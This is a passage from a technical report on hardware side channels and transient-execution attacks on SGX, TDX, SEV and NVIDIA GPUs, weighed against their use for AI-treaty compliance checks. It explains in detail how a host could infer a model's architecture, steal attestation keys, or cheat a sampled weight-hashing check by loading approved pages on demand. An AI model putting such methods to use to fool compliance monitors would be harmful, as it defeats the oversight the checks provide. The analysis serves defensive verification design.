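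The cache shows which lines an enclave has used since the attacker last looked, but not in what order. Looking more often reveals the order. *SGX-Step*, an attack framework by Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx (2017), lets an attacker look after every instruction. It sets the processor's timer to interrupt the enclave almost as soon as it resumes, a technique called single-stepping. A later paper on the tool by Van Bulck and Piessens describes how the attacker's own code can then run between one enclave instruction and the next. *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems*, by Hähnel, Cui and Peinado (2017), presented two channels besides page faults that hostile operating systems could use.

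The number of steps leaks information even if the attacker can't observe the cache. Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024) explain in *TDXdown* that an attacker who knows the program can combine step counts with page faults to work out which instructions it executed, even when they all lie on one page. In the approved-list example, each comparison takes a fixed number of instructions, so the count shows exactly where the search stopped. Identifying one model in ten takes 3.3 bits. Page accesses to the list reveal none of them, cache accesses reveal 2.3, and the instruction count reveals all 3.3.

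Intel and academic researchers released a defence called AEX-Notify in 2022. According to *SEV-Step* (2023), it tells an enclave that an interrupt has occurred and lets it run its own code before resuming. That code loads the next instruction and its data into the cache, so the instruction finishes too quickly for the timer to interrupt it reliably. *Obelix* (2025) reports that some older processors do not receive the protection. *AEX-NStep* (2025) describes attacks on SGX that count interrupts and infer an enclave's progress statistically, without exact instruction counts. AEX-Notify therefore makes single-stepping harder, but an attacker who can observe repeated runs still has some way to follow the enclave's progress.

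### Confidential virtual machines

Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls it SEV. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode for GPUs works only alongside one of them. According to Gu and colleagues, the protected virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they move to the GPU and has the authority to configure the GPU. A compliance check on the host's processor would probably run in such a machine too.

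Intel designed TDX with earlier attacks in mind. A trusted program called the TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the protected machine. When an interrupt stops the machine, the module gets control first and checks for signs of single-stepping. It treats the interrupt as normal if the machine has moved far enough through its code, or if enough time has passed since it started running. Otherwise, the module switches off interrupts and lets the machine run a random number of further instructions, up to 32, before returning control to the hypervisor.

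Wilke and colleagues found a way around the time test. The module measures time with a clock that ticks at a constant rate, but the hypervisor can slow the processor core until a single instruction lasts long enough to look like normal progress. On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon, they stepped through 1.26 million instructions and counted them without error.

They also exploited the random run of instructions itself, in an attack they call StumbleStepping. The module executes those extra instructions one at a time, and each time it accesses a data structure at an address known to the hypervisor. A program on another core can detect these accesses through the cache and count them. The count becomes noisier over longer runs, so distinguishing two paths that differ by a couple of instructions may take repeated measurements.

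To show that small differences matter, Wilke and colleagues attacked how two cryptographic libraries, wolfSSL and OpenSSL, choose the nonce for an ECDSA signature. Leaked information about this number is what exposed the TPMs' keys. The libraries start with an oversized random number and reduce it to the allowed range, using a loop whose length depends on the number's leading bits. On one 160-bit curve, the loop exposed 15 bits of the nonce in about one signature in 70,000. On most of the other curves they examined, it exposed fewer bits but far more often. A check that signed its verdicts with such a library would expose its key to anyone who could count its instructions. wolfSSL's developers have fixed the flaw, and OpenSSL's acknowledged it and began work on a fix.

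Intel announced the results in October 2024, a year after Wilke and colleagues reported them. In its announcement, *TDXDown* (2024), Intel rated the single-stepping flaw 2.5 out of 10 for severity, said it posed "very little risk in real world environments", and updated the defence in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. It considered StumbleStepping outside the scope of that defence. Wilke and colleagues report that Intel referred them to its guidance on writing applications that do not leak in this way.

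After the fix, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025) presented new single-stepping techniques for TDX in *TDXploit*. They also found that a standard instruction for clearing cache lines bypasses Intel's cache defences and lets the host monitor any memory location in a protected machine. They used this method to recover an encryption key by observing 8,986 encryptions by an AES program that uses lookup tables. When they added single-stepping, they recovered the secret behind a user's one-time login codes from a single observation. A later Google security review of TDX 1.5 cites TDXdown and TDXploit as research that bypasses the single-stepping protections.

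The hypervisor can also still cause page faults under TDX. It can no longer edit the page table for private memory, but Wilke and colleagues note that the TDX module lets it block any page temporarily, and they used this to find out which code page was running. The forum post *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* proposes that Intel remove this function or restrict it to memory that the machine shares with the host. The post adds that TDX does not guarantee that a machine will keep running, so Intel could also let a protected machine hold on to its memory.

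AMD's SEV has no equivalent of the TDX module. *SEV-Step* reported no known defence against single-stepping on SEV in 2023, and *Obelix* found none two years later for SEV or for Arm's design. SEV also exposes the processor's performance counters, which count events such as completed instructions, branches taken and cache misses. According to Xu and colleagues, SGX prevents these counters from exposing enclaves. On SEV, a host that compares the counters before and after a single step can tell what kind of work the instruction did.

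Researchers used performance counters to recover secrets in an attack called CounterSEVeillance. Gast, one of the researchers, told SecurityWeek that its assumptions about the attacker are very similar to those of TDXdown. AMD replied in an advisory that SEV does not protect performance counters. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) suggests that auditors could check compliance by comparing readings from the same counters with the work that a data centre declares, but cites CounterSEVeillance as a reason for caution.

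The flaw in the TDX time test is the only one of these problems that a vendor has clearly fixed. Intel and AMD largely leave the rest to software. A tutorial by Van Bulck et al. quotes Intel as saying that "it is the enclave developer's responsibility to address side-channel attack concerns". For a treaty, the developer would be whoever writes the compliance check, and a state relying on the check would need to audit it for secret-dependent memory access as well as for correct verdicts.

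### What the traces reveal about neural networks

Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices. On an ordinary processor, libraries such as OpenBLAS cut each matrix into tiles that fit in the cache and call the same routine for each tile, so the number of calls depends on the matrix's dimensions. If a tile is 256 columns wide, a matrix with 1,024 columns takes four passes and one with 4,096 takes sixteen.

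An attacker can observe these calls through the cache. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, used them to infer how many matrix multiplications a network performs and the dimensions of the matrices. For VGG, an image-recognition network, the attack cut the number of possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ (about 116 bits of uncertainty) to 16 (4 bits), few enough to test one by one.

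Large language models are a different target because accelerators do most of the multiplication, and their caches are separate from the host's. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed models from traffic on the memory and PCIe buses, and note that encryption makes such attacks harder. Computation that stays on the host's processor is more exposed. A language model's tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes, looks up pieces of text in a large table, much as Hunspell looks up words. In 2026 researchers used these lookups to recover users' prompts from a language model inside a TDX virtual machine, with a single record of its memory accesses.

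The same weakness could affect a compliance check. The local language model that Petrie and Aarne suggest for reading kernel logs would need a tokenizer to process every log. If the model ran in a protected virtual machine on a foreign cloud, the cloud operator might reconstruct the text of the logs, which describe the job in detail.

The accelerator itself exposes less to the host. Gu and colleagues read the H100's main block of control registers from the host in about 4.2 million small reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In Confidential Computing mode, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%, and 99.78% returned zero. NVIDIA does not document what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot rule out that one of those 1,042 values changes during a check.

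Page faults on the accelerator also look different from those in an enclave. When a GPU program accesses memory that is unavailable, the GPU System Processor encrypts the fault report and places it in a buffer that the host can read. Gu and colleagues found that the pointer to the buffer's current position still leaks, so a host could probably count the faults without learning which addresses caused them.

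### What a weight-hashing check would give away

Suppose the check runs in a protected virtual machine on the host and hashes one tensor at a time. The model has 32 layers, which together take up 13 GB at two bytes per weight. Each layer has four matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, three of 4,096 × 11,008, and two vectors of 4,096.

| Tensor | Number per layer | Size | 4 KB pages |
|---|---|---|---|
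| 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 4 | 33.6 MB | 8,192 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 matrix | 3 | 90.2 MB | 22,016 |
| Vector of 4,096 | 2 | 8 KB | 2 |

After each tensor, the check finishes its fingerprint, looks up the next tensor and starts again. If the code for these steps is on a different page from the hashing loop, the host sees a recognisable page fault at every boundary between tensors. The host can then count the data pages between these faults. The same pattern of nine tensors appears 32 times, which gives the number of layers.

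Most of the model's other details can be worked out from the sizes of its tensors. A vector of 8 KB holds 4,096 numbers, which is the width of the model. The larger matrix holds about 45.1 million weights, and dividing by 4,096 gives 11,008 for its other dimension. If a tensor starts in the middle of a page, the page count is off by one, which is a large error for a vector that covers only two pages. Counting cache lines resolves this, because the vector fills exactly 128 of them. With the 2 MB pages that these processors also support, the matrices still cover 16 and 43 pages, but the vectors are too small to measure this way.

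The content of the weights is much safer. SHA-256 performs the same operations in the same order regardless of the data, so the memory trace of a sensibly written hash depends on how much data it reads, not on the values. Decrypting the weights first could be riskier, since the AES program that Rauscher and colleagues attacked used lookup tables whose access pattern depends on the key.

A verifier who knows how long the check normally takes might notice the attack, but a normal running time is only weak evidence that no attack took place. At the 490 nanoseconds per fault that Xu and colleagues measured on Haven, trapping all 3.2 million pages would add 1.5 seconds to a check that otherwise takes 1.3 seconds at 10 GB/s. But the host could trap only the few hundred boundaries of the 288 tensors, which would add less than a millisecond, and estimate the size of each tensor from the time between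 faults.

Optimizer state (the running averages that training maintains) would also be recognizable in the memory trace. The serving job with 60 GB of weights and the training job with four numbers per weight take equally long to hash, but if the check reads everything in memory tensor by tensor, the training job's trace shows the same list of sizes four times. Training software may store the running averages at higher precision, which doubles their sizes but keeps them in the same proportions.

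Hashing all the weights as one string of bytes would remove the boundaries and reveal only the total size. Gloria Z warns that this kind of shortcut can weaken the check. If a scheme does not specify how the values are arranged, two models with very different properties may have the same fingerprint. For example, a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix and an 11,008 × 4,096 matrix can consist of the same bytes. The check could hash a list of the dimensions along with the weights, but it would have to read that list without revealing its length.

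If the check read the weights through a small, reused buffer, page faults would not reveal the model's total size, because the check would keep touching the same pages. The host could still count how often the buffer filled. With a 64 MB buffer, a 13 GB model needs about 200 refills and a 60 GB model more than 900. A check that instead reserves memory to match the model's size reveals that size even earlier, when it requests the memory from the host.

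Who could collect this information depends on who controls the host. A foreign cloud operator can block pages, monitor the cache and interrupt the check at will. It may already know the model's total size from the volume of encrypted traffic to the accelerator, so the main additional leak is the model's structure. It might already know the structure too, because software often loads a model one tensor at a time and the transfer sizes could show the same pattern.

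A co-tenant on the same processor can observe the enclave only through the cache, not through page faults or performance counters. A remote verifier can use none of these channels unless it also controls software on the host.

A workload owner who runs its own host could use page faults to cheat on a check that saves time by hashing only a random sample of the weights. Each fault pauses the check when it tries to read a particular page. If the check reads the weights from memory that the host can alter, the owner could run a forbidden model, keep the approved one on disk, and load each page the check needs before letting it resume.

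Gloria Z describes a test that would make such cheating harder. The auditor asks for a quick computation on data that should be in the accelerator's HBM, and a chip that has to fetch the data from elsewhere misses the deadline. The deadline would need to be shorter than the time needed to load a page from disk, but long enough to allow for ordinary delays when the job is using memory heavily.

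## Transient-execution attacks and the keys that sign verdicts

Page faults, cache timings and instruction counts reveal facts about a job, such as the number of layers in a model, but transient-execution attacks can reveal the contents of memory. From 2018 onwards, researchers used them to read data inside SGX enclaves, including the keys that enclaves use to prove they are genuine. Writing a compliance check carefully gives limited protection because the underlying flaws are in the processor.

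### Why discarded instructions leave traces

A fast processor works on many instructions at once. If one has to wait for data from memory, the processor starts later ones in the meantime, which is called out-of-order execution. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) explain in *SgxPectre Attacks* that the processor still makes results final in the original order and corrects any errors at that point.

Speculative execution goes further. When a program reaches a branch, where it can continue in more than one way, the correct path may still be undetermined. The processor predicts the path from the program's earlier behaviour and starts executing along it. This saves time if the prediction is correct; otherwise the processor discards the results and goes back to the branch.

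Transient instructions are instructions that the processor starts and later discards. Discarding them restores the registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but does not undo their changes to the cache. Suppose one transient instruction reads a secret byte, and the next uses that byte to choose which of 256 memory slots to load, one for each possible value. If the byte is 77, slot 77 enters the cache and stays there after the processor discards both instructions. An attacker who then times a read of every slot finds that slot 77 is faster than the rest.

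The cache attacks on neural networks and cryptographic libraries work only if the victim's own memory accesses depend on the secret. In a transient-execution attack, the transient instructions create that dependence, so an attacker can recover any byte those instructions can reach.

### SgxPectre and the enclave's own code

SgxPectre makes an enclave transiently run the wrong part of its own code. The processor stores its branch predictions in hardware that enclaves share with ordinary programs. Chen and colleagues used a program outside the enclave to train the processor to predict a jump to a chosen place in the enclave's code. When the enclave reached the matching branch, the processor transiently ran the instructions at that place, which read a secret and left a trace in the cache.

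The attack assumes that the attacker controls the operating system, can start the enclave and knows its code. The enclave must also contain a suitable sequence of instructions. Chen and colleagues found such sequences in the libraries that developers use to build enclaves, including Intel's own, so almost any enclave could have been vulnerable.

Chen and colleagues read enclave memory and registers, then attacked Intel's quoting enclave, which holds a machine's attestation key and signs statements on behalf of other enclaves. The quoting enclave saves that key on disk, encrypted with a second key called a sealing key. They read the sealing key from the quoting enclave's memory, which was enough to decrypt the attestation key. If a compliance check relied on such an attestation key, theft of the key would undermine trust in every verdict signed with it.

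Intel responded by updating the processor's microcode, the low-level code that controls how it carries out instructions. The update clears the stored predictions at the enclave's boundary, and Chen and colleagues found that it stopped their attack. Intel's attestation service also reports when a signature comes from a processor without the update. These measures could not protect secrets that a machine had received before the update. Someone who had already extracted an attestation key could still produce a valid signature, although the service would mark it as outdated.

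### Foreshadow and the page table

In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) presented an attack that makes no assumptions about the enclave's code. Removing risky instruction sequences from an enclave can in theory stop SgxPectre, but it does nothing against Foreshadow.

SGX normally returns a dummy value when a program outside an enclave tries to read the enclave's memory, so transient instructions have nothing to leak. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, explain that this safeguard applies only after the ordinary page-table check succeeds. The operating system can make the check fail by marking the enclave's page as unavailable, as it does in a page-fault attack. Before the processor reports the fault, it passes the real data to transient instructions.

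The attack works only on data in the L1 cache, the processor's smallest and fastest, where enclave data is unencrypted. An operating system can put the data there without running the enclave, because SGX lets it move encrypted enclave pages out of protected memory and back, and bringing a page back loads its decrypted contents into L1. By combining this with SGX-Step, an attacker could read all of an enclave's memory and registers at any point in its execution. The basic attack needs no special privileges, so another customer on the same server could also attempt it.

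Van Bulck and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclave and forged statements that Intel's attestation service accepted. The signature scheme hid which machine had signed, so an attacker could use one stolen key to vouch for any number of fake enclaves until Intel revoked it. A treaty could tie each verdict to a named chip, which would confine the damage from one theft to that chip. However, a workload owner could easily repeat a software attack on every machine it controls.

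Defences against the earlier Spectre and Meltdown attacks did not stop Foreshadow. Fixing it required new microcode and changes to operating systems and hypervisors. The processor now clears the L1 cache when it leaves an enclave, and a machine can be fully trusted only with Hyper-Threading switched off, because that feature lets two programs use one core at the same time. According to the researchers' *Foreshadow* website, Intel confirmed that the flaw affected all its SGX-capable Core processors at the time but none of its SGX-capable Atom processors.

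### Leaks from internal buffers

Even after the cache was cleared, data could remain in small buffers inside the processor. Values pass through these buffers on their way to or from memory, and old contents stay there until something overwrites them. In 2019 several teams showed that an attacker's instruction could transiently read these old contents. Intel named the attacks microarchitectural data sampling.

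*ZombieLoad* (2019) describes a transient-execution attack that recovered encryption keys and SGX sealing keys. The attacker had to run code on the same core as the victim, either alongside it or immediately afterwards, and could read only recently loaded values. Intel's repair clears the buffers that hold these values when the processor leaves an enclave, but this does not help while the attacker is sharing the core. *ZombieLoad* described disabling Hyper-Threading as the only workaround at the time.

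*CacheOut* describes a 2020 attack that let the attacker choose what to read. The attacker waits until the operating system has cleared the buffers, then pushes selected data out of the L1 cache and into one of them. The attack extracted neural-network weights from other programs and other virtual machines, which is very close to what a workload owner would want a compliance check to protect. In another test, it recovered a program's RSA key after about 40 seconds of sampling and 10 seconds of calculation.

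In *SGAxe*, van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin used the same technique on Intel's quoting enclave and obtained attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel classed as trusted. They then set up a Twitter bot that would sign any attestation statement sent to it. The remedy was another microcode update, after which Intel would invalidate all earlier attestation keys.

CrossTalk, published alongside SGAxe, removed the need for an attacker to share a core with the enclave. It reads a buffer that all the cores use for certain instructions, including the one that supplies random numbers to enclaves. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) reports that the researchers extracted an ECDSA signing key from an enclave on another core by observing the random numbers that supplied the secret nonces for its signatures. Intel's fix lets only one core use the buffer at a time and clears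 it after use.

Researchers kept finding leaks after 2020. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, lists Downfall (2023), which exposes the contents of registers that encryption instructions commonly use. According to the survey's table of affected processors, Intel's Ice Lake and Rocket Lake processors were immune to Foreshadow, the 2019 buffer attacks, CacheOut and CrossTalk. Both were vulnerable to Downfall and to ÆPIC Leak, a 2022 leak of enclave memory that did not affect the older processors in the table.

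### What an attacker could take from a compliance check

These attacks read memory in small pieces, so the time they take depends on how much data the attacker wants. If an attacker could extract 1,000 bytes a second from an enclave that hashes a 13 GB model, copying the whole model would take about 150 days.

| Target | Size | Time at 1,000 bytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | 32 bytes | 0.03 seconds |
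| Names and dimensions of 288 tensors, at 50 bytes each | 14 KB | 14 seconds |
| All the weights | 13 GB | 150 days |

The real rate depends on the attack and the processor, but whatever the rate, the key and the model's architecture are far easier to take than the complete weights. Making the check always run for the same time and touch the same pages would not make any of them harder to take, because the attacker reads the data directly.

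A foreign cloud operator would want the architecture and perhaps part of the weights, while a workload owner that runs its own host would want the signing key.

The owner might also want the check's random numbers. If a check hashes only a random sample of the weights, the owner could use these numbers to learn in advance which blocks must match the approved model, without needing page faults. This is an inference from CrossTalk, which researchers demonstrated on cryptographic keys.

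### A dedicated processor compared with an enclave

The attacks depend on several conditions. An enclave on a general-purpose host processor meets nearly all of them, while a secure element with a simple in-order core, which completes each instruction before starting the next, would meet few. The comparison below is inferred from how the published attacks work.

| Condition | Check in an enclave on the host | Check on a simple in-order secure element |
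|---|---|---|
| The processor runs instructions before it knows whether they should run | Yes, constantly | Rarely or never |
| The attacker's code shares a core, cache or buffer with the check | Yes, because the host decides what runs where | No, if the element runs only approved code |
| A hostile operating system manages the check's memory | Yes in SGX; partly in a protected virtual machine | No |
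| The signing key passes through hardware that other programs use | Yes | No, if the element keeps it inside |

Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that the guarantee processor is easier to audit because it can be smaller and simpler than a full accelerator system and is under less pressure to be fast. They contrast it with high-performance host processors, where security competes with other priorities and researchers sometimes find serious enclave flaws.

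The advantage depends on the element staying simple. Some in-order cores still predict branches and fetch instructions ahead of time, so an auditor would need to examine the actual design. Petrie and Aarne also want a guarantee processor powerful enough to recompute part of an accelerator's work, and perhaps to run a language model that reviews logs. Using a large out-of-order core for this would bring back the first condition in the table. A small core that passes the heavy arithmetic to a separate matrix unit would avoid this.

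It is equally important that the guarantee processor run only approved code. If it also ran tests or plug-ins written by the workload owner, hostile code would again share hardware with the key. Existing candidates are difficult to judge on any of these points because, as Petrie and Aarne note, the designs of such on-chip processors are generally proprietary. The GPU System Processor uses the open RISC-V instruction set, but that specifies only which instructions the processor supports, not how its hardware carries them out.

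A simple core can still leak through other channels. In the TPM-Fail experiments, trusted platform modules leaked their keys through variations in signing time, a channel unrelated to transient execution.

An intermediate design would run the check in an enclave and keep the signing key in a secure element, so reading the enclave's memory would not reveal the key. However, the secure element must distinguish the check's requests from requests forged by the host. If the enclave authenticates with its own secret, an attacker who reads that secret can get the element to sign a false pass, so the check's code and its key both need to be on the protected processor.

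Checks on NVIDIA accelerators may also inherit the host's weaknesses, because Confidential Computing depends on a protected virtual machine on the host. But the SGX attacks do not automatically work on such machines, so researchers have to test each flaw against each processor.

### Does the SGX record rule out enclaves for treaties?

Gloria Z considers today's enclaves unacceptably vulnerable for use under an international treaty, where a state may own the hardware and have enormous resources to attack it. She cites software bugs and physical attacks as well as side channels. Cyber Security News' *New WireTap Attack Break Server SGX To Exfiltrate Sensitive Data* describes a physical attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025, showing that tapping a server's memory bus could reveal its attestation key.

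Slow security updates strengthen the case against enclaves. SGX updates arrive through the BIOS, the software that starts the computer, because the operating system cannot be trusted to install them. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined six major flaws and six motherboard vendors, and found that the vendors had updates for half of their products about 52 days after a flaw became public. A machine running an hourly compliance check would sign more than 1,200 verdicts in that time.

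A verifier could refuse verdicts from machines without the update, since attestation reports the version, but this would also shut out honest owners whose vendors had not yet released it. Commercial users of SGX have faced the same choice. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports that PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, continued to accept outdated machines, and that the researchers extracted disc decryption keys from it. They also bought a vulnerable computer, used it to join the Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private, and extracted the network's master decryption key.

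Intel learned in December 2021 of the flaw that exposed the Secret Network, and researchers published it in August 2022. Intel first planned to restore full trust in the affected machines in March 2023, then brought the date forward to November 2022, with some popular servers and desktops to follow in January 2023. An attacker who kept a flaw secret would have even longer to exploit it. *CacheOut* warns that its attacks are very unlikely to leave traces in ordinary log files, so a verifier might never learn that someone had taken a key.

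defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs* draws a broader conclusion from CacheOut, that the industry's ability to understand and fix processor bugs is still immature. The 2018 Foreshadow paper takes a more favourable view of enclaves. In a passage quoted by Anjuna, a company that helps customers use SGX, it calls the flaw an implementation bug that "does not in any way undermine the architectural design" of SGX.

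Gloria Z also argues that a long list of flaws does not prove the approach wrong. Complex systems have bugs, and she expects continued attacks, repairs and more open hardware designs to build confidence over the years. The number of published flaws partly reflects how much attention SGX has received. A secure element with no published flaws may have had fewer people trying to break it.

This defence is persuasive about enclaves as a technology, but it is weaker for a treaty that relies on a particular chip in a particular year. Vendors have repeatedly repaired known flaws, but a verifier also needs confidence about unknown ones, and ÆPIC Leak shows that a newer processor can introduce a leak its predecessors lacked. SGX.Fail advises developers to use SGX as one of several defences and to plan for the next failure. Petrie and Aarne similarly see a role for enclaves in international agreements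 while better hardware is under development, supported by tamper evidence, intelligence work and independent sensors.

Any such plan would also have to deal with old verdicts. Replacing a key restores confidence in later checks, but the verifier cannot tell which earlier passes were genuine or check a job that has already ended. It would need other evidence from the period, such as power records or saved copies of the model that the owner had committed to at the time.

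## Shared hardware inside AI servers

When two programs use the same cache, link or memory controller at once, each delays the other. A program that repeatedly times its own work can therefore tell when the other program is active, and sometimes how much data it is moving. Access controls do not stop this because the first program never accesses the other's data. Such contention occurs even when hardware works as designed, whereas transient-execution attacks rely on processor flaws that vendors can repair.

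On shared hardware, the observer of a compliance check is usually a co-tenant who rents another GPU in the same server, or part of the same GPU. The largest training runs normally have no co-tenants because the owner keeps whole servers to itself. Smaller jobs on rented machines are more exposed. An owner would also be exposed if an agreement let the verifier run its own software on the server.

### Caches and load/store units on one GPU

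The streaming multiprocessors of an NVIDIA GPU run threads in groups of 32, and all the threads in a group carry out the same instruction together. Almost every memory access passes through the multiprocessor's load/store unit. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, measured how long this unit takes on three generations of GPU. For data already in the nearest cache, they found that the A100 and H100 follow an exact formula:

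latency = base + (*T* − 1) + 2(*b* − 1)

The base is 32 clock cycles when each thread reads 4 bytes from consecutive addresses. The other two terms depend on which addresses the threads read.

- *T* comes from checking whether the data is in the cache. Four lookup units share this work, and each handles one 128-byte cache line per cycle. The line's address determines which unit handles it, and *T* is the number of lines that fall to the busiest unit.
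- *b* comes from reading the data. The memory has 32 banks, and *b* is the number of different words that the threads need from the busiest one.

When 32 threads read 32 different lines with no bank conflicts, the load takes 39 cycles if the lines are spread evenly over the lookup units and 63 if one unit handles them all, even though the program reads the same amount of data in both cases.

Han and Talbot used these differences to recover a complete AES encryption key. Their AES program looked up values in a table at positions that depended on the key, so the key affected the timing through bank conflicts. Keeping 32 copies of the table, one in each bank, is a known way to avoid these conflicts, but the lookup units still leaked the key. On the H100, the attack needed 1 million timings with this layout, compared with 25 million for the ordinary table. Han and Talbot timed the encryption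 directly on the GPU under clean conditions, so a remote attacker would need more measurements.

A compliance check that runs on the accelerator's compute units could leak in the same way if it looks up secret values in a table, as a tokenizer or table-based decryption does. Hashing the weights with SHA-256 doesn't require such lookups.

### Links between GPUs

Programs on different GPUs can share an NVLink connection. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) ran a spy program that repeatedly copied 256 bytes across a link and timed each copy. A transfer of only 4 bytes by another program could delay the copy by more than 10%.

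They then tried to identify 18 programs from the pattern of delays: ten neural networks in training and eight molecular simulation benchmarks. On a cloud machine where the victim used two GPUs, the best classifier reached an F1 score of nearly 97%. (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 100% is perfect.) The best score fell to 73% when the victim used eight GPUs. The classifier was trained on 40 recordings of each program, so it recognised known models and did not reconstruct unknown ones.

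The timing attack works only when the spy and the victim share a virtual machine. Zhang and colleagues found a leak between virtual machines through NVLink's performance counters, which add up the traffic of every program on the link. NVIDIA offers a driver patch that restricts these counters, but a spy who rents a virtual machine can install an older driver in it. The tests covered NVLink on the P100 and V100, not the later versions on the A100 and its successors.

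The flexHEG operation counter would add traffic to NVLink, because each message would carry a log of the accelerators that contributed to it. For a job on 100 accelerators, the log takes 2.8 KB, or 11 NVLink packets. Zhang and colleagues saw consistent delays once the competing transfer exceeded a single packet, but the job's own messages are usually far larger than the log and would hide most of its effect.

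### Reading a model from the PCIe bus

Attackers with physical access to a server can also attach a probe to the bus between the host and the GPU. Two studies showed how much attackers could learn from this traffic before vendors began to encrypt it.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, assumed that the attacker could see memory addresses, timings and the sizes of transfers, but no data. Each layer of a neural network runs as one or more kernels, and each kernel reads and writes characteristic amounts. Classifying kernels by these amounts alone misidentified about 30% of them. Hu and colleagues borrowed a method from speech recognition, which uses the surrounding words to interpret an unclear one. Networks tend to repeat the same short sequences of layers, so the neighbouring layers helped to identify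 each layer.

For ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, the method recovered the layer sequence with one layer missing and one extra. The average error rate rose only from 0.08 with 5% random noise in the measured volumes to 0.16 with 30% noise. Hu and colleagues used a software profiler to emulate the bus readings, so the experiment did not test a physical probe.

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) placed a commercial bus analyser between the host and three consumer GPUs and recorded the unencrypted traffic while a model processed a single image. Only 1–2% of the millions of packets were useful, but these contained the weights and the kernels. By matching the kernels to a database of known layer types, they rebuilt whole models in 5 to 17 minutes. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

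NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode now encrypts this PCIe traffic. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that most models still run without it, partly because it slows responses by roughly 10–20%. It also notes that a serving system copies the weights to the accelerator once, at start-up, and leaves them there. A check that reads the weights back over PCIe every hour would send them across the bus another 24 times a day. Without encryption, each check would expose the full weights to a probe on the bus. Encryption would hide the values but not necessarily how much data was sent.

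### Separate GPUs, shared host memory

Giving each customer a separate GPU removes contention inside the chip, but the GPUs in a server still exchange data with the same host memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program on one GPU can use this memory to learn about a job on another, without special privileges, performance counters or an NVLink connection.

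The attacker reserves a buffer in host memory and has its GPU read from it repeatedly, timing the reads with the GPU's own clock. When the victim's GPU writes to host memory, its writes and the attacker's reads go through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes to the memory chips, which slows the attacker's reads.

Song and colleagues first compared two artificial victim workloads on a workstation with two GPUs. Both wrote to host memory at 4 GB/s, but one kept reusing a small region while the other spread its writes over a large one. The attacker's read time stayed near its idle level when the victim used the small region and rose by about 80 nanoseconds when it used the large one. The read time increased with the number of distinct pages the victim touched and levelled off near 24 MiB, or about 6,000 pages of 4 KB.

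The likely cause is the IOMMU, a unit that translates the memory addresses a device uses into physical ones. It keeps recent translations in a small cache and looks up the rest in tables in host memory. A transfer that touches more pages than the cache covers would cause extra reads of these tables, which compete with the attacker's reads.

To test this, Song and colleagues switched address translation off and then on again. The signal disappeared and then returned, which is strong evidence that the IOMMU is involved. However, they did not observe the table reads directly, and switching off translation may have changed other parts of the data path.

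The strong signal appeared only when the GPU wrote to host memory, while transfers in the other direction changed the attacker's read time by 3 nanoseconds or less. Transfer speed also affected the read time, but only with a large enough footprint. Each additional GB/s added about 1 nanosecond at 8 MiB and 3.8 nanoseconds at 128 MiB.

### Inferring the length of a model's answers

Song and colleagues used the channel against language models that were too large for their GPU's memory allocation or were configured to keep some of their data in host memory. These models write to host memory while they generate text, so a longer answer disturbs the attacker's reads for longer. The attacker learned how duration relates to answer length from one run of the victim program and applied this to a fresh run.

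The attacker's estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths when the experimenters set those lengths in advance, and between 0.71 and 0.80 when models ended their answers naturally. A correlation of 1 would mean that the attacker ranked every answer correctly by length.

The attacker could also sometimes tell that a model had refused a request, because some models' refusals are much shorter than their answers. The table gives this result as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

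| Victim | Writes to host memory | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and preset answer lengths | Sustained | Length, with a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.998 |
| A 14-billion-parameter model on SGLang, a second serving program | About 6 GB/s, sustained | Length, with a rank correlation of 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Sustained | Refusals, with a balanced accuracy of 0.955 |
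| Mistral-7B | Sustained | No refusals, because it answered forbidden prompts at full length |
| A 7-billion-parameter model on vLLM with LMCache | Short bursts | Nothing |

The correlations include only runs in which the attacker could tell where one answer ended and the next began. Song and colleagues tested nine fresh victim processes across the three larger models, and the attack failed on three of the nine. In some cases the attacker's normal read time drifted and hid answers, and in others the detector split one answer into several. Answers less than about a second apart merged, so the attack would not work on a busy server that handles many requests at once. The attack also needed the host memory to be under load already, although an attacker can create that load.

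The last row of the table describes a production system that combines vLLM, a widely used serving program, with LMCache, which lets it store conversation data in host memory. Song and colleagues tried four configurations, including one that wrote at up to 8.47 GB/s, and the attacker never did better than chance. They think this is because the system writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with pauses between them. In a separate test with artificial traffic, they found no leak when the average rate was below about 2 GB/s.

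That threshold comes from one run on one server and probably differs between machines. On the workstation, the attacker detected a model that wrote less than 1 GB/s. The production system and the SGLang victim also ran on different hardware, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of bursts.

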